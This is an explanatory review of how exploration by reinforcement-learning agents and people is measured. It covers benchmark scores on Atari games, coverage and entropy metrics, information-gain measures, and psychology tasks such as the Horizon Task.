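For several years the best-known test of exploration was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game for the Atari 2600. To earn the first points, the player must climb down a ladder, make several jumps, avoid an enemy, climb another ladder and pick up a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN with epsilon-greedy scored 0 after 200 million frames. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gave an agent a bonus for screens unlike those it had seen before. After 50 million frames, this agent had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the same agent without the bonus had visited two.

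Newer bonuses achieved higher scores, but often with a different learning algorithm and a different amount of training. One later result used 1.97 billion frames, while an earlier one had used 100 million.

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) varied only the exploration method. They trained the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames with each method and averaged the results over five runs. Some methods used bonuses based on *pseudo-counts*, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens. Random network distillation (RND) and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) base their bonuses on prediction errors, which tend to be larger in unfamiliar situations. The baseline agent explored only with epsilon-greedy, which the bonus agents also used.

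They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was customary, and then ran them on the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore with rare rewards. The final scores were:

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS version) | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 |
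| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −35.9 |

The bonuses raised the score severalfold on *Montezuma's Revenge* but did little or nothing on the other six games. Across all 60 Atari games, RND scored higher than epsilon-greedy in 25 and lower in 34, often by small margins. RND, the newest bonus, was also hardly better than the older pseudo-counts on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game that had made both famous.

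Ali Taïga and colleagues checked whether the choice of tuning games or the length of training could explain their results. The overall results stayed the same when they tuned the pseudo-count and RND bonuses on five other games, and when they trained for a billion frames. In the longer runs, only RND made further progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and most scores on the hard games levelled off.

These results suggest that much of the apparent progress came from better learning algorithms. The games were classed as "hard exploration" because DQN with epsilon-greedy did badly on them, but Rainbow with epsilon-greedy no longer did. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), attributes the gains to agents getting better at working out which past actions led to a reward. The results don't show that bonuses are useless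 in general, since Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit that a bonus would give a weaker learner.

Go-Explore, which returns to promising places it has already reached and explores from there, later scored far higher on *Montezuma's Revenge*, at over 400,000. It sorts game situations into groups, and its designers have to decide which situations count as different. Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022), in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, point out that telling the program to distinguish whether the agent has a key increases exploration by several orders of magnitude. They replaced the hand-made groups with a representation that the agent learns. Their method explored more than Go-Explore in a maze, a robot-arm task, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*.

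Theory has had limited influence on these methods. In 2026, Vernade and colleagues found little, if any, work connecting algorithms with regret guarantees to the rules of thumb used to train neural networks.

### What a score says about exploration

High reward is good evidence of exploration only if the agent could hardly have earned it without exploring. *Freeway* doesn't meet this condition, even though it is on the list of hard games. Epsilon-greedy scored 32.3 on it after only 10 million frames, close to the best final score of any method.

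Prior knowledge can also replace exploration. The agent that always plays A is an extreme case. Go-Explore's treatment of keys is a milder one, because the designers had already worked out something the agent would otherwise have had to discover. A language model may have been trained on a guide to the game. Shuffling details the agent could have learned in advance, as deep sea does with its buttons, removes some of this advantage.

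An agent can also have low regret in a single run by luck. Suppose an agent picks one of two machines at random at the start and never switches. With win rates of 0.6 and 0.5, its average regret over 1,000 plays is 50, the same as the coin flipper's. But in half of its runs the regret is zero, and anyone who saw only one of those runs would think the agent had explored perfectly. Repeated runs reveal the problem. Researchers who test language models also count *suffix failures*, runs in which the agent never picks the best option again after a certain point.

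Harder tasks also help, because an agent that succeeds repeatedly on the largest deep sea grids has not done so by chance. In 10,000 episodes, an agent that acts at random reaches the corner at least once with probability 0.46 if N = 14, about 0.01 if N = 20, and about one in 100,000 if N = 30.

Low reward is even weaker evidence about exploration, because an agent can find what it needs and fail to use it. Berseth (2025) stresses in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that a neural-network agent must compress its experience into the network before it can act on it. Such an agent may find good solutions during training and still end up with a policy that earns much less. Some researchers therefore split regret into a part caused by not finding good solutions and a part caused by not using the ones the agent found.

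A low score can come from a lack of memory rather than poor exploration, as another experiment in the Behaviour Suite shows. The agent sees a signal at the start of every episode and must choose the matching action at the end, so it has to remember the signal but doesn't have to search for it. Bootstrapped DQN, the best explorer in deep sea, learned nothing once the episode was longer than one step, because it has no memory. A2C, which had failed in deep sea, has a memory and did well for up to 30 steps. Ranking the two agents' exploration by these scores alone would wrongly put A2C first.

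*Montezuma's Revenge* allows a more direct check, because the game's memory records which room the player is in. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* gave its agent a novelty bonus and also changed how it learned from delayed rewards. Without that change, the agent with the bonus still explored far more than the one without it, judging by the rooms it entered, regardless of its score.

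## Coverage, novelty and information gain

The rooms an agent enters in *Montezuma's Revenge* are evidence of how much it has explored, regardless of its score. In other tasks, an evaluator can record which states the agent visited or estimate how much it could have learned from them. Neither approach needs a reward, so both work for agents that have no task yet.

### Coverage and state entropy

*Coverage* is the share of reachable states that an agent has visited at least once. It treats a state the agent crossed once the same as one it visited a thousand times. *State entropy* measures how evenly the agent divides its visits among the states:

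H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of all visits that went to state s. The result is in bits. Its maximum for n states is log₂ n, which the agent reaches by visiting every state equally often. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalised score between 0 and 1.

Suppose three agents each make 100 visits in a maze with four rooms:

| Agent | Visits to each room | Coverage | State entropy | Normalised |
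|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1 | 2.00 bits | 1.00 |
| Lopsided | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.24 bits | 0.12 |
| Two rooms only | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 0.50 |

The even and the lopsided agent have the same coverage, but if the rewards in the rooms vary from visit to visit, the lopsided agent has gathered very little information about three of them. The agent that visited only two rooms has a higher entropy than the lopsided agent, even though it missed half of the maze. Coverage and entropy can therefore rank two agents in opposite orders.

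State entropy also differs from policy entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next actions. An agent that follows a fixed tour of the maze has zero policy entropy but can still reach the maximum state entropy.

Both measures also depend on which visits the evaluator counts. If an agent goes left in every episode of the first half of training and right in every episode of the second half, its entropy over the two corridors is 1 bit for all of training but zero for each half. For a trained agent in a new maze, only the visits in that maze are relevant.

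*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) measured both coverage and normalised entropy. Its agent repeatedly picks a target state and tries to reach it. The agent scores each target by dividing its estimated reachability by the number of visits, so it prefers states that it can probably reach and has seldom visited. The paper compared this agent with two earlier target-picking methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, and with random exploration, using 20 runs of each.

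Three of the tasks were small grids. One had separate rooms, and the agent was more likely to start in some than in others. Another had a room the agent could enter but not leave, and the third had a narrow passage near the start. All the methods reached full coverage on these grids, so coverage alone could not distinguish them. Their entropies differed substantially, and SUN's was the highest. In the grid with the narrow passage, AdaGoal and DISCOVER made a large share of their visits near one corner.

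Coverage was more informative in the larger tasks. Averaged over training and over nearly all the environments, the scores were:

| Method | Coverage | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| AdaGoal | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| DISCOVER | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Random | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Random exploration covered less than half as much as SUN, but its entropy was only a fifth lower, largely because of the logarithm in the formula. Yang and colleagues divided each continuous dimension into 50 bins, which gives 2,500 bins for a task with two dimensions. An agent that spreads its visits evenly over just a tenth of these bins has a normalised entropy of 0.71, so an agent may score high even if it never visits most of them.

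Low or falling entropy isn't always a fault either. In a pendulum swing-up task, SUN's entropy fell during training. The agent can reach the rare positions only by building momentum, so it passes through the common positions many times on the way to each rare one. An even spread of visits may be physically impossible, and the evaluator would have to know the highest achievable entropy to judge how far the agent fell short.

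### Continuous states

In a continuous space, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Dividing the space into bins solves this problem only when there are few dimensions. The lunar lander task in *SUN* has eight dimensions, so 50 bins per dimension would make 39 trillion bins, nearly all of them empty whatever the agent did. Yang and colleagues therefore used the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimate, which uses the distances between visited states.

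The idea is that visited states lie close together where the agent spends much of its time. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020), in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?*, give the usual nearest-neighbour formula for the density of visits at a point x:

q(x) = k / (n · V · R^d)

Here n is the number of visited states, d is the number of dimensions, and R is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. V is the volume of a ball with radius 1, so V · R^d is the volume of the ball around x that just reaches the k-th neighbour. The formula divides the share of visits inside this ball by its volume. Averaging −ln q(x) over the visited states estimates the entropy, and the Kozachenko-Leonenko version adds a correction for the limited number of samples.

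For example, if one agent visits points 20 centimetres apart along a corridor and another visits the same number of points 2 centimetres apart, the second agent's estimated entropy is lower by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. In d dimensions, the difference would be d times as large.

However, the estimate depends on the units. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres adds 4.6 nats per dimension without any change in behaviour, so a single value can't be interpreted by itself. If a state includes both position and speed, the evaluator also has to decide how many metres count as much as one metre per second. That choice affects which states are neighbours and may change which agent scores higher.

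### Testing the measures on known distributions

Hollenstein and colleagues tested several measures on artificial data, where they could see how well the points filled the space. All the measures work offline, meaning that an evaluator computes them from recorded states after training, whatever algorithm produced the states. Three came from earlier research:

- The bin count is the share of equal-sized bins that contain at least one visited state.
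- The bounding-box mean is the average side length of the smallest box around all the visited states, with sides parallel to the axes.
- The nuclear norm is the sum of the variances of the visited states along each dimension.

The bounding box and the nuclear norm can be misleading measures of coverage, even in one dimension. If an agent spreads its visits evenly between 0 and 1, the bounding box has length 1 and the variance is 0.083. If it instead makes half its visits at 0 and half at 1, the bounding box is just as long, but the variance is 0.25. The nuclear norm is therefore three times as high, even though the agent visited nothing between the two ends.

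The experiments used four kinds of distribution in 25 dimensions. The first was a uniform cloud that grew past the limits of the space, and the excess points then piled up on the boundary. The second was a bell-shaped cloud that widened around the centre. The third and fourth were pairs of bell-shaped clouds, which widened in the third and moved apart in the fourth.

The bin count was useless in so many dimensions, because even two bins per dimension make 33 million bins. As the two clouds widened, the bounding-box mean quickly reached its maximum and stopped being informative. When the clouds moved apart, neither the bounding-box mean nor the nuclear norm reflected the large empty region between them. The nuclear norm also fell at one point while the clouds were still widening, for no obvious reason.

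As an alternative, Hollenstein and colleagues proposed the *uniform relative entropy*, which compares the distribution of visits Q with a uniform distribution U over the whole space:

X = −KL(U ‖ Q) − KL(Q ‖ U)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical, so the highest possible score is 0, for perfectly even visits. KL(Q ‖ U) is the gap between the agent's state entropy and the maximum. KL(U ‖ Q) becomes very large when the agent neglects part of the space. In the maze with four rooms, the lopsided agent scores −3.29 nats, of which 1.22 come from its low entropy and 2.08 from the neglected rooms. The agent that saw only two rooms scores minus infinity, although estimates from samples remain finite.

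The new measure behaved better overall, but its results depended on the estimator. One estimator used the ratio of uniform points to visited points among each point's neighbours. Its score fell correctly when the uniform cloud piled up on the boundary, which the density formula above did not detect. The density formula did better when the two clouds moved apart, because the ratio estimator had reached its limits. An evaluator would have to try both on data similar to the agent's before trusting either.

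Using the uniform distribution as the target is also a choice, and Hollenstein and colleagues recommend a different target when there is a rough idea of where the goal lies. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) generalises this by giving each state-action pair a weight for its importance or difficulty. When the parameter ρ is 1, the best agent is the one whose visits diverge least from these weights. As ρ grows, the result depends increasingly on the single pair with the fewest visits relative to its weight.

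Changing ρ can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose the four rooms have equal weights, one agent divides 100 visits as 40, 40, 10 and 10, and another divides them as 31, 31, 31 and 7. At ρ = 1, the second agent is better because its divergence is 0.16 nats, compared with 0.22 for the first. In the worst case, the first agent is better because its least visited room got 10 visits, compared with 7 for the second. Which ranking is more appropriate depends on the purpose of the exploration.

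In a follow-up, *How does the type of exploration-noise affect returns and exploration*, Hollenstein, Saveriano and colleagues used agents that acted only at random in simulated physical tasks. They compared Gaussian noise, which is independent at every step, with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts and so tends to push in the same direction for a while. They ran each agent for 100,000 steps and repeated every setting 50 times.

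On a bounded plane, the drifting noise tended to leave the agent stuck at the edges. The nuclear norm was higher for this agent, while the uniform relative entropy was higher for the agent with Gaussian noise, which covered the plane better. In a pendulum task, the drifting noise produced more exploration and more reward. In a task with a hopping robot, noise that produced more exploration led to less reward. None of these agents used its observations, so all the differences in coverage came from the noise and the physics of the task.

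### The path of policies through training

Coverage and entropy pool all visits and ignore the order in which they happened. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks how an agent's policy changes during training. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Studying exploration in RL*.

Each policy produces a characteristic distribution of visits over pairs of states and actions, called its *occupancy measure*. To compare two policies, Nkhumise and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance from the theory of optimal transport. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand, it is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. Training then traces a path from the first policy to the last, and two numbers describe it:

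- The *effort of sequential learning* is the length of the path divided by the direct distance between its ends.
- The *optimal movement ratio* is the share of the path's length that brought the policy closer to the final one.

For example, suppose a corridor has squares numbered 0 to 4 and we ignore the actions. If four successive policies spend all their time on squares 0, 3, 1 and 4 respectively, the path length is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 and the direct distance is 4, so the effort is 8/4 = 2. The first and last moves, which total 6, brought the policy closer to square 4, so the optimal movement ratio is 6/8, or 0.75.

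Nkhumise and colleagues interpret a low effort as efficient exploration. Their results for a grid of five by five squares with frequent rewards show why this needs care. The table gives averages over 40 runs:

| Algorithm | Effort | Optimal movement ratio | Policy updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, always random while learning | 6.3 | 0.61 | 672 |
| SAC | 9.3 | 0.58 | 1,480 |
| DQN | 12.4 | 0.54 | 226 |
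| Q-learning, always greedy | 15.5 | 0.53 | 176 |
| PSRL | 23.2 | 0.52 | 34 |
| UCRL2 | 47.2 | 0.49 | 61 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, and SAC is a neural-network method that rewards varied actions. PSRL is a form of Thompson sampling for tasks with many steps, and UCRL2 chooses actions optimistically, like a UCB agent. UCRL2 and PSRL explored the grid purposefully and needed the fewest updates, but they had the highest effort because their policies changed a lot from one update to the next. The purely random learner learned slowly but had the lowest effort, because its policy changed little as it learned.

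The ranking also depends on the task. With rare rewards, DQN had the highest effort, at 137, and SAC the lowest, at 28. When moves had random outcomes, PSRL did best on every reported measure. The effort therefore describes how directly a policy changed, which depends on the learning rule as well as the data the agent collected. The method also assumes that the last policy is optimal. This was often untrue in the random grid, where DQN succeeded in only 24% of runs.

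### Novelty, prediction error and information gain

An agent may learn a lot or nothing from visiting a state. Researchers use three main quantities to estimate how much there was to learn. Most began as bonuses for training agents, but an evaluator can also compute them for any agent's recorded behaviour.

*Count-based novelty* is high for states the agent has rarely visited. One version is the bonus 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) instead uses the negative logarithm of the state's share of all visits.

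*Prediction error* is the difference between what the agent expected to observe and what it observed. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) describes the version used in the intrinsic curiosity module. A neural network predicts a compressed description of the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the agent receives the squared error as a bonus.

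*Expected information gain* is how much an observation is likely to change the agent's beliefs. It compares the belief after the observation (the posterior) with the belief before it (the prior) and averages over the possible observations o:

IG = E_o [ KL( posterior given o ‖ prior ) ]

Mantiuk and colleagues introduce the difference between these quantities with a child who has two new toys. One lights up every time the child presses a button, while the other flickers at random. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior for how often each toy lights up. It presses each button 100 times, and the random toy lights up on 50 of them. For the next press that makes the light come on, the values are:

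| Measure | Either toy, first press | Reliable toy, after 100 presses | Random toy, after 100 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based novelty, 1/√N | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Expected information gain, in nats | 0.193 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Prediction error stays at 0.25 for the random toy because a fair coin remains unpredictable however much experience the agent has. An agent that seeks prediction error can therefore get stuck on the random toy forever, as it can with the noisy TV. Expected information gain falls for both toys, since the agent soon learns how often each lights up.

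Counts also fail if the TV shows a different picture every time, because each picture is then a new state with the maximum bonus of 1. The intrinsic curiosity module is designed to avoid distractions by training its compressed description to keep only what helps identify the agent's actions. This helps with a TV in the background, but less with one the agent controls, because the picture then depends on the agent's actions.

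In theory, expected information gain solves the noisy-TV problem, but unlike the value of information, it still rewards useless knowledge. Evaluators also have to decide whose beliefs to use. If they use those of their own model, the result measures how much a good learner could have learned from the agent's observations, so even an agent with no memory could score highly.

### Curious agents and human players

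Mantiuk and colleagues compared novelty and information gain with *empowerment*, which measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's action and the next state, where mutual information is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If four actions lead reliably to four different squares, empowerment is 2 bits. It is zero on ice where the agent slides in a random direction whatever it does.

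The agents explored a small map with walls, slippery ice, and lava that ended the episode. Their only rewards were the measures being tested. In one experiment, the agents knew their exact position and kept a table of what each action had led to. After 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain had discovered the most states. It also died often, because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed at the start and never died. Adding the two rewards gave the most discoveries per death.

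In another experiment, the agents used Dreamer, a neural-network method that learns an internal description of the world from images. The agent that sought novelty explored least, judging by the variety of its observations and actions. Its internal description kept changing slightly, so familiar places still counted as new. The agent that sought information gain did well when the map behaved predictably. When walls moved at random, it watched them and rarely reached the goal, even though the entropy of its observations was high.

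This second failure occurred even though information gain fell to almost nothing in the table of toys, because the formula was different. For Dreamer, Mantiuk and colleagues compared the agent's prediction of the current state before seeing the image with its estimate afterwards. Suppose the agent has learned perfectly that the random toy lights up half the time. It predicts 50% before each press and knows the answer afterwards, so this version of information gain stays at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on every press. It measures surprise about what happened rather than learning about how the world works. The name "information gain" is therefore a poor guide to whether a measure can handle a noisy TV.

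In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) studied which measures correlate with successful exploration in people. In their study, 24 adults and 26 children played Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and try to survive. Nobody told the players the goal, and they could play for up to 20 minutes. The researchers scored each player's exploration by the achievements they unlocked and the share of the map they visited.

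Adults explored better than agents trained on novelty or entropy, and the agents needed over a hundred times as many steps as people to reach similar scores. Adults and children with higher state entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more achievements, but information gain was not consistently related to achievements. In all groups, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking new states may guide exploration better early on, and that seeking control may guide it better later.

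The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. A state in this study includes the player's inventory, so a player who makes a new tool unlocks an achievement and also enters a new state. Entropy and achievements are therefore bound to rise together to some extent. Total empowerment is a sum over states and counts untried actions as giving little control, so it also tends to grow as the player tries more things.

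The result for information gain has a similar problem. The researchers approximated information gain by the growth of log(1 + N), where N is how often the player had taken an action in a state, which is a form of count-based novelty. As they point out, a player can score highly by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter have no effect. The study therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to information.

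One of the trained agents, APT, received a reward for high state entropy but had lower entropy than the other trained agents. The reward was based on entropy in an abstract space learned by a neural network, whereas the evaluation used inventories and nearby objects, so training APT to maximise the first measure didn't guarantee a high score on the second.

### Scoring against chance

Most of these quantities change over time even if the agent keeps choosing actions in the same way, because almost everything is new at the start and little is left to discover later. A drop in novelty could mean that the agent has stopped exploring or that it has already explored nearly everything.

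Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct for this by comparing each choice with a random one. They asked five language models to choose laboratory experiments, whose results they looked up in existing datasets. In one dataset, an experiment is a combination of one of 4 bases, 12 ligands, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, which makes 1,728 combinations from 26 ingredients and settings. They measured three things:

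- Novelty is the share of components in which a proposed experiment differs from the most similar one already tested.
- Rarity is high if the proposal uses components that have seldom appeared in earlier experiments.
- Coverage gain is the share of all ingredients and settings that the proposals use for the first time.

They subtracted from each value the value for a uniform draw from the untested experiments, given the same history. A result of 0 means the agent explored as much as it would have by choosing at random, and a negative result means it explored less.

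The correction can be large. After one experiment, a second chosen at random would use 3.75 new ingredients or settings on average, a coverage gain of 0.14. If only two ligands remain untried after 45 experiments, the average coverage gain of a random experiment is about 0.007. An agent whose coverage gain fell from 0.14 to 0.007 would seem to have stopped exploring, even though its gain equalled the average for a random experiment both times.

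Akke and colleagues also compared the models with statistical methods for choosing experiments. Language models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to the experiments already in their history than every statistical method except directed evolution, which changes one component of the best experiment so far. Comparing agents at the same stage matters here too, because the average distance to earlier experiments shrinks as the history grows.

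The comparison is harder to construct in a maze, because the agent can only step to a neighbouring square, whereas a chemist can pick any untested combination next. A fair baseline would be a random walk that starts from the agent's current square, with the same record of visited squares and the same number of steps left.

A score above chance doesn't prove that an agent seeks information. A script that works through a list of experiments without repeating any component until it has to would beat a random draw on coverage gain. An agent can also score below chance while choosing its experiments sensibly. Once it has good evidence that one ligand is far better than the others, the most useful thing left to learn may be the effect of temperature, and its experiments will then differ only in temperature.

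### How the description of states affects the result

Every measure in this section depends on what the evaluator counts as a state. In small grid worlds, Kayal and colleagues recorded the different observations an agent had seen and the different positions it had occupied. The two can differ because the agent sees only part of the grid. Many positions in a large empty room look identical, so an agent can walk across it without adding to its observation coverage.

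Yang and colleagues also ran the same tasks with two kinds of input. When the agents received a compact code for each square, a bonus for rarely seen observations gave the best results in every environment. When the agents received images, the researchers had to group similar ones before counting them, and the bonus did badly in most environments. They note that nearly every image observation is unique, so all counts are about equal and no longer indicate what is new.

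Wide coverage may be of little use even with a suitable description. Kayal and colleagues tested DIAYN, a method that rewards an agent for developing several behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. With the compact codes, and after further training on the task reward, DIAYN had the highest coverage of observations and positions in most environments, but it generally had the lowest reward of all the methods. It favoured places that were easy to tell apart, such as corners, over those that mattered for the task.

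None of the measures shows why the agent went where it did. Suppose four rooms form a ring. One agent always moves clockwise, another flips a coin at each step to decide its direction, and a third heads for whichever room it knows least about. In the long run, all three can have a coverage of 1 and a state entropy close to 2 bits, and an observer could learn the same amount from each agent's visits. If a sign at the entrance revealed everything about one room, the third agent would have less reason to go there, while the other two would visit it as often as before.

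## Telling information seeking from random choice

To find out whether an agent responds to what it has yet to learn, an evaluator has to control what the agent knows when it chooses. Psychologists developed ways to do this with people, and most of these methods also work for software agents.

### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, introduced the Horizon Task. A participant plays many short games, each with a new pair of slot machines. In the version that Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Random Exploration is Random*, every play pays between 1 and 100 points. A machine's payouts vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 8, and the averages of the two machines differ by 4 to 30 points. A game has three stages:

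1. The screen shows whether the participant will get one free choice or six.
2. The participant makes four forced choices, for which the computer picks the machine. In some games, this means one play of one machine and three of the other. In the rest, it means two plays of each.
3. The participant chooses freely, once or six times, and tries to earn as many points as possible.

The main analysis covers only the first free choice. At that point, the participant has the same amount of information about the machines whether one choice remains or six, so only the horizon differs.

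Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, take two measures from this choice. When one machine has been played once and the other three times, they count how often people pick the less-played machine, since another play of it reveals more. When each has been played twice, neither machine is more informative, so they treat a pick of the machine that has paid less as noise. They define directed exploration as the increase in picks of the less-played machine when the horizon goes from one to six, and random exploration as the corresponding increase in picks of the lower-paying machine.

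The measures compare choices at two horizons because people differ in how much they like or avoid the unknown and in how variable their choices are. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, the games with one free choice provide a baseline for both. An agent with a fixed bonus for unfamiliar machines would pick the less-played machine equally often at both horizons, so it would score zero for directed exploration. An agent that chose by coin flip would score zero on both measures.

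### Information bonus and decision noise

The simple rates can also reflect other influences, such as a preference for one side of the screen. Researchers therefore fit a model to the choices as well. Luo and colleagues give the standard one, in which the probability of choosing machine a over machine b is

p(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + α·ΔI + B) / η))

Here ΔR is the average payout seen from a minus the average seen from b. ΔI is 1 if the participant has played a less often, −1 if they have played b less often, and 0 after two plays each. B is the preference for one side. The *information bonus* α is the number of points a participant would give up to play the machine they have played less. The *decision noise* η determines how weakly the choice depends on the total.

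The following table applies the formula to the less-played machine, with no side preference:

| Information bonus | Decision noise | It has paid 10 points less | It has paid the same | It has paid 10 points more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

If the less-played machine has paid less, a larger bonus and more noise both make people pick it more often, so an evaluator who looked only at choices of this worse-looking machine couldn't distinguish the two. If it has paid the same or more, a larger bonus still makes people more likely to pick it, while more noise leaves the probability at 0.50 or lowers it towards 0.50.

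Wilson and colleagues found that both the information bonus and decision noise increased with the horizon. Zajkowski and colleagues then showed that one can change without the other. When they used magnetic pulses to inhibit an area at the front of the brain, the information bonus in games with six free choices fell by about 4.8 points, but they found no effect on decision noise.

However, an optimistic starting expectation can look like an information bonus. For example, an agent might expect 70 points from any new machine and give this expectation the weight of one play. If both machines have given 50 points on average, its estimate is (70 + 50)/2 = 60 for a machine it has played once and (70 + 3 × 50)/4 = 55 for one it has played three times. The agent prefers the less-known machine by 5 points without valuing information. Zajkowski and colleagues found this trade-off between starting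 expectation and information bonus in their own fits. Comparing horizons helps here too, as long as the agent has the same starting expectation at both horizons.

### Why the first four choices are forced

People tend to play the machine that pays more, so they soon know it better. Suppose an agent has made ten free choices, nine of machine A and one of machine B, and A has paid more. The agent now knows less about B, and B also looks worse. If the agent plays B next, we can't tell from that choice alone whether it was seeking information or made a random slip.

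The forced choices remove this link. In the data from Zajkowski and colleagues, there was almost no correlation between how good a machine was and how often the participant had played it up to the first free choice, but a strong correlation developed over the next few choices. They argue that this confound had affected brain research, where some studies defined exploration as choosing the more informative option and others as choosing the less rewarding one. Both groups of studies had linked exploration to the same brain area, but in most tasks the two definitions apply to largely the same choices.

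### Relative and total uncertainty

The Horizon Task doesn't detect exploration in some agents that respond to uncertainty. Thompson sampling, for example, doesn't depend on the horizon, so it would score zero for both directed and random exploration. In 2018, Samuel Gershman designed a related test that varies uncertainty instead of the horizon. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras ran it online with 116 people in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (2018).

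Each person played 30 pairs of machines, ten times per pair. Each machine was labeled "safe" if it always paid the same amount or "risky" if its payouts varied, but the labels didn't show which machine was better. After one play, a person knew exactly what a safe machine paid but was still somewhat uncertain about a risky one.

The analysis uses an ideal learner's estimates for the two machines and the standard deviations of its beliefs about them, σ₁ and σ₂. *Relative uncertainty* is RU = σ₁ − σ₂, and *total uncertainty* is TU = √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A UCB agent's choices depend on relative uncertainty because of its bonus. A Thompson sampling agent compares two random draws, one for each machine. If V is machine 1's estimate minus machine 2's, the difference between the draws has mean V and standard deviation TU, so the agent picks machine 1 with probability Φ(V/TU), where Φ is the cumulative normal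 distribution.

For example, if two risky machines have estimates 4 points apart, a Thompson sampling agent with this experiment's settings picks the better-looking machine with probability 0.78 after one play of each and 0.95 after five. If both machines are safe, it is almost certain to pick the better-looking one after one play of each. If one machine is risky, the other is safe and their estimates are equal, it picks each half the time, whereas a UCB agent prefers the risky one.

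Gershman's model combines both influences:

P(machine 1) = Φ(w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU)

A positive w₂ indicates directed exploration, and a positive w₃ indicates choices that become more random as total uncertainty grows. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* points out that if both are zero, only softmax choice remains. Softmax favours the machine with the higher estimated value more strongly as its lead grows, regardless of uncertainty.

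The results suggested that people mix information seeking with random choice. Changing relative uncertainty shifted their preference towards the risky machine, and changing total uncertainty changed how closely their choices followed the estimated values. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras compared models by pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than a constant guess and 1 for perfect prediction. A model using only the estimated values scored 0.245. Adding relative uncertainty raised the score to 0.317, and also adding V/TU raised it to 0.332. V/TU alone scored only 0.075, so pure Thompson sampling describes people poorly.

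People might also follow the estimates less closely with two risky machines because they have learned the averages less well. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras acknowledge this possibility but argue that it isn't the whole explanation, because the full model fits better.

In their paper, "random exploration" has a narrower meaning than in most of the literature. It covers only variability that grows with total uncertainty, so the constant noise of an epsilon-greedy agent doesn't count. Their test also doesn't show whether an agent takes the horizon into account, since a UCB agent ignores the horizon but still shows a clear effect of relative uncertainty. The Horizon Task does test for this.

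### How random is random exploration?

Decision noise in these models is whatever the model fails to explain, so it could include regular patterns that the researchers didn't think of. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) investigated this by showing 65 people the same games twice, with identical forced choices and payouts. They separated the two versions by several minutes so that people wouldn't notice the repetition.

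If people's choices depend only on what the game shows them, they should choose the same machine both times they see the same game. If they pick the lower-paying machine at random with probability p, their two choices should differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42% for p = 0.3. The actual rate fell between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimated that about 14% of the variability came from a consistent response to the game, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%.

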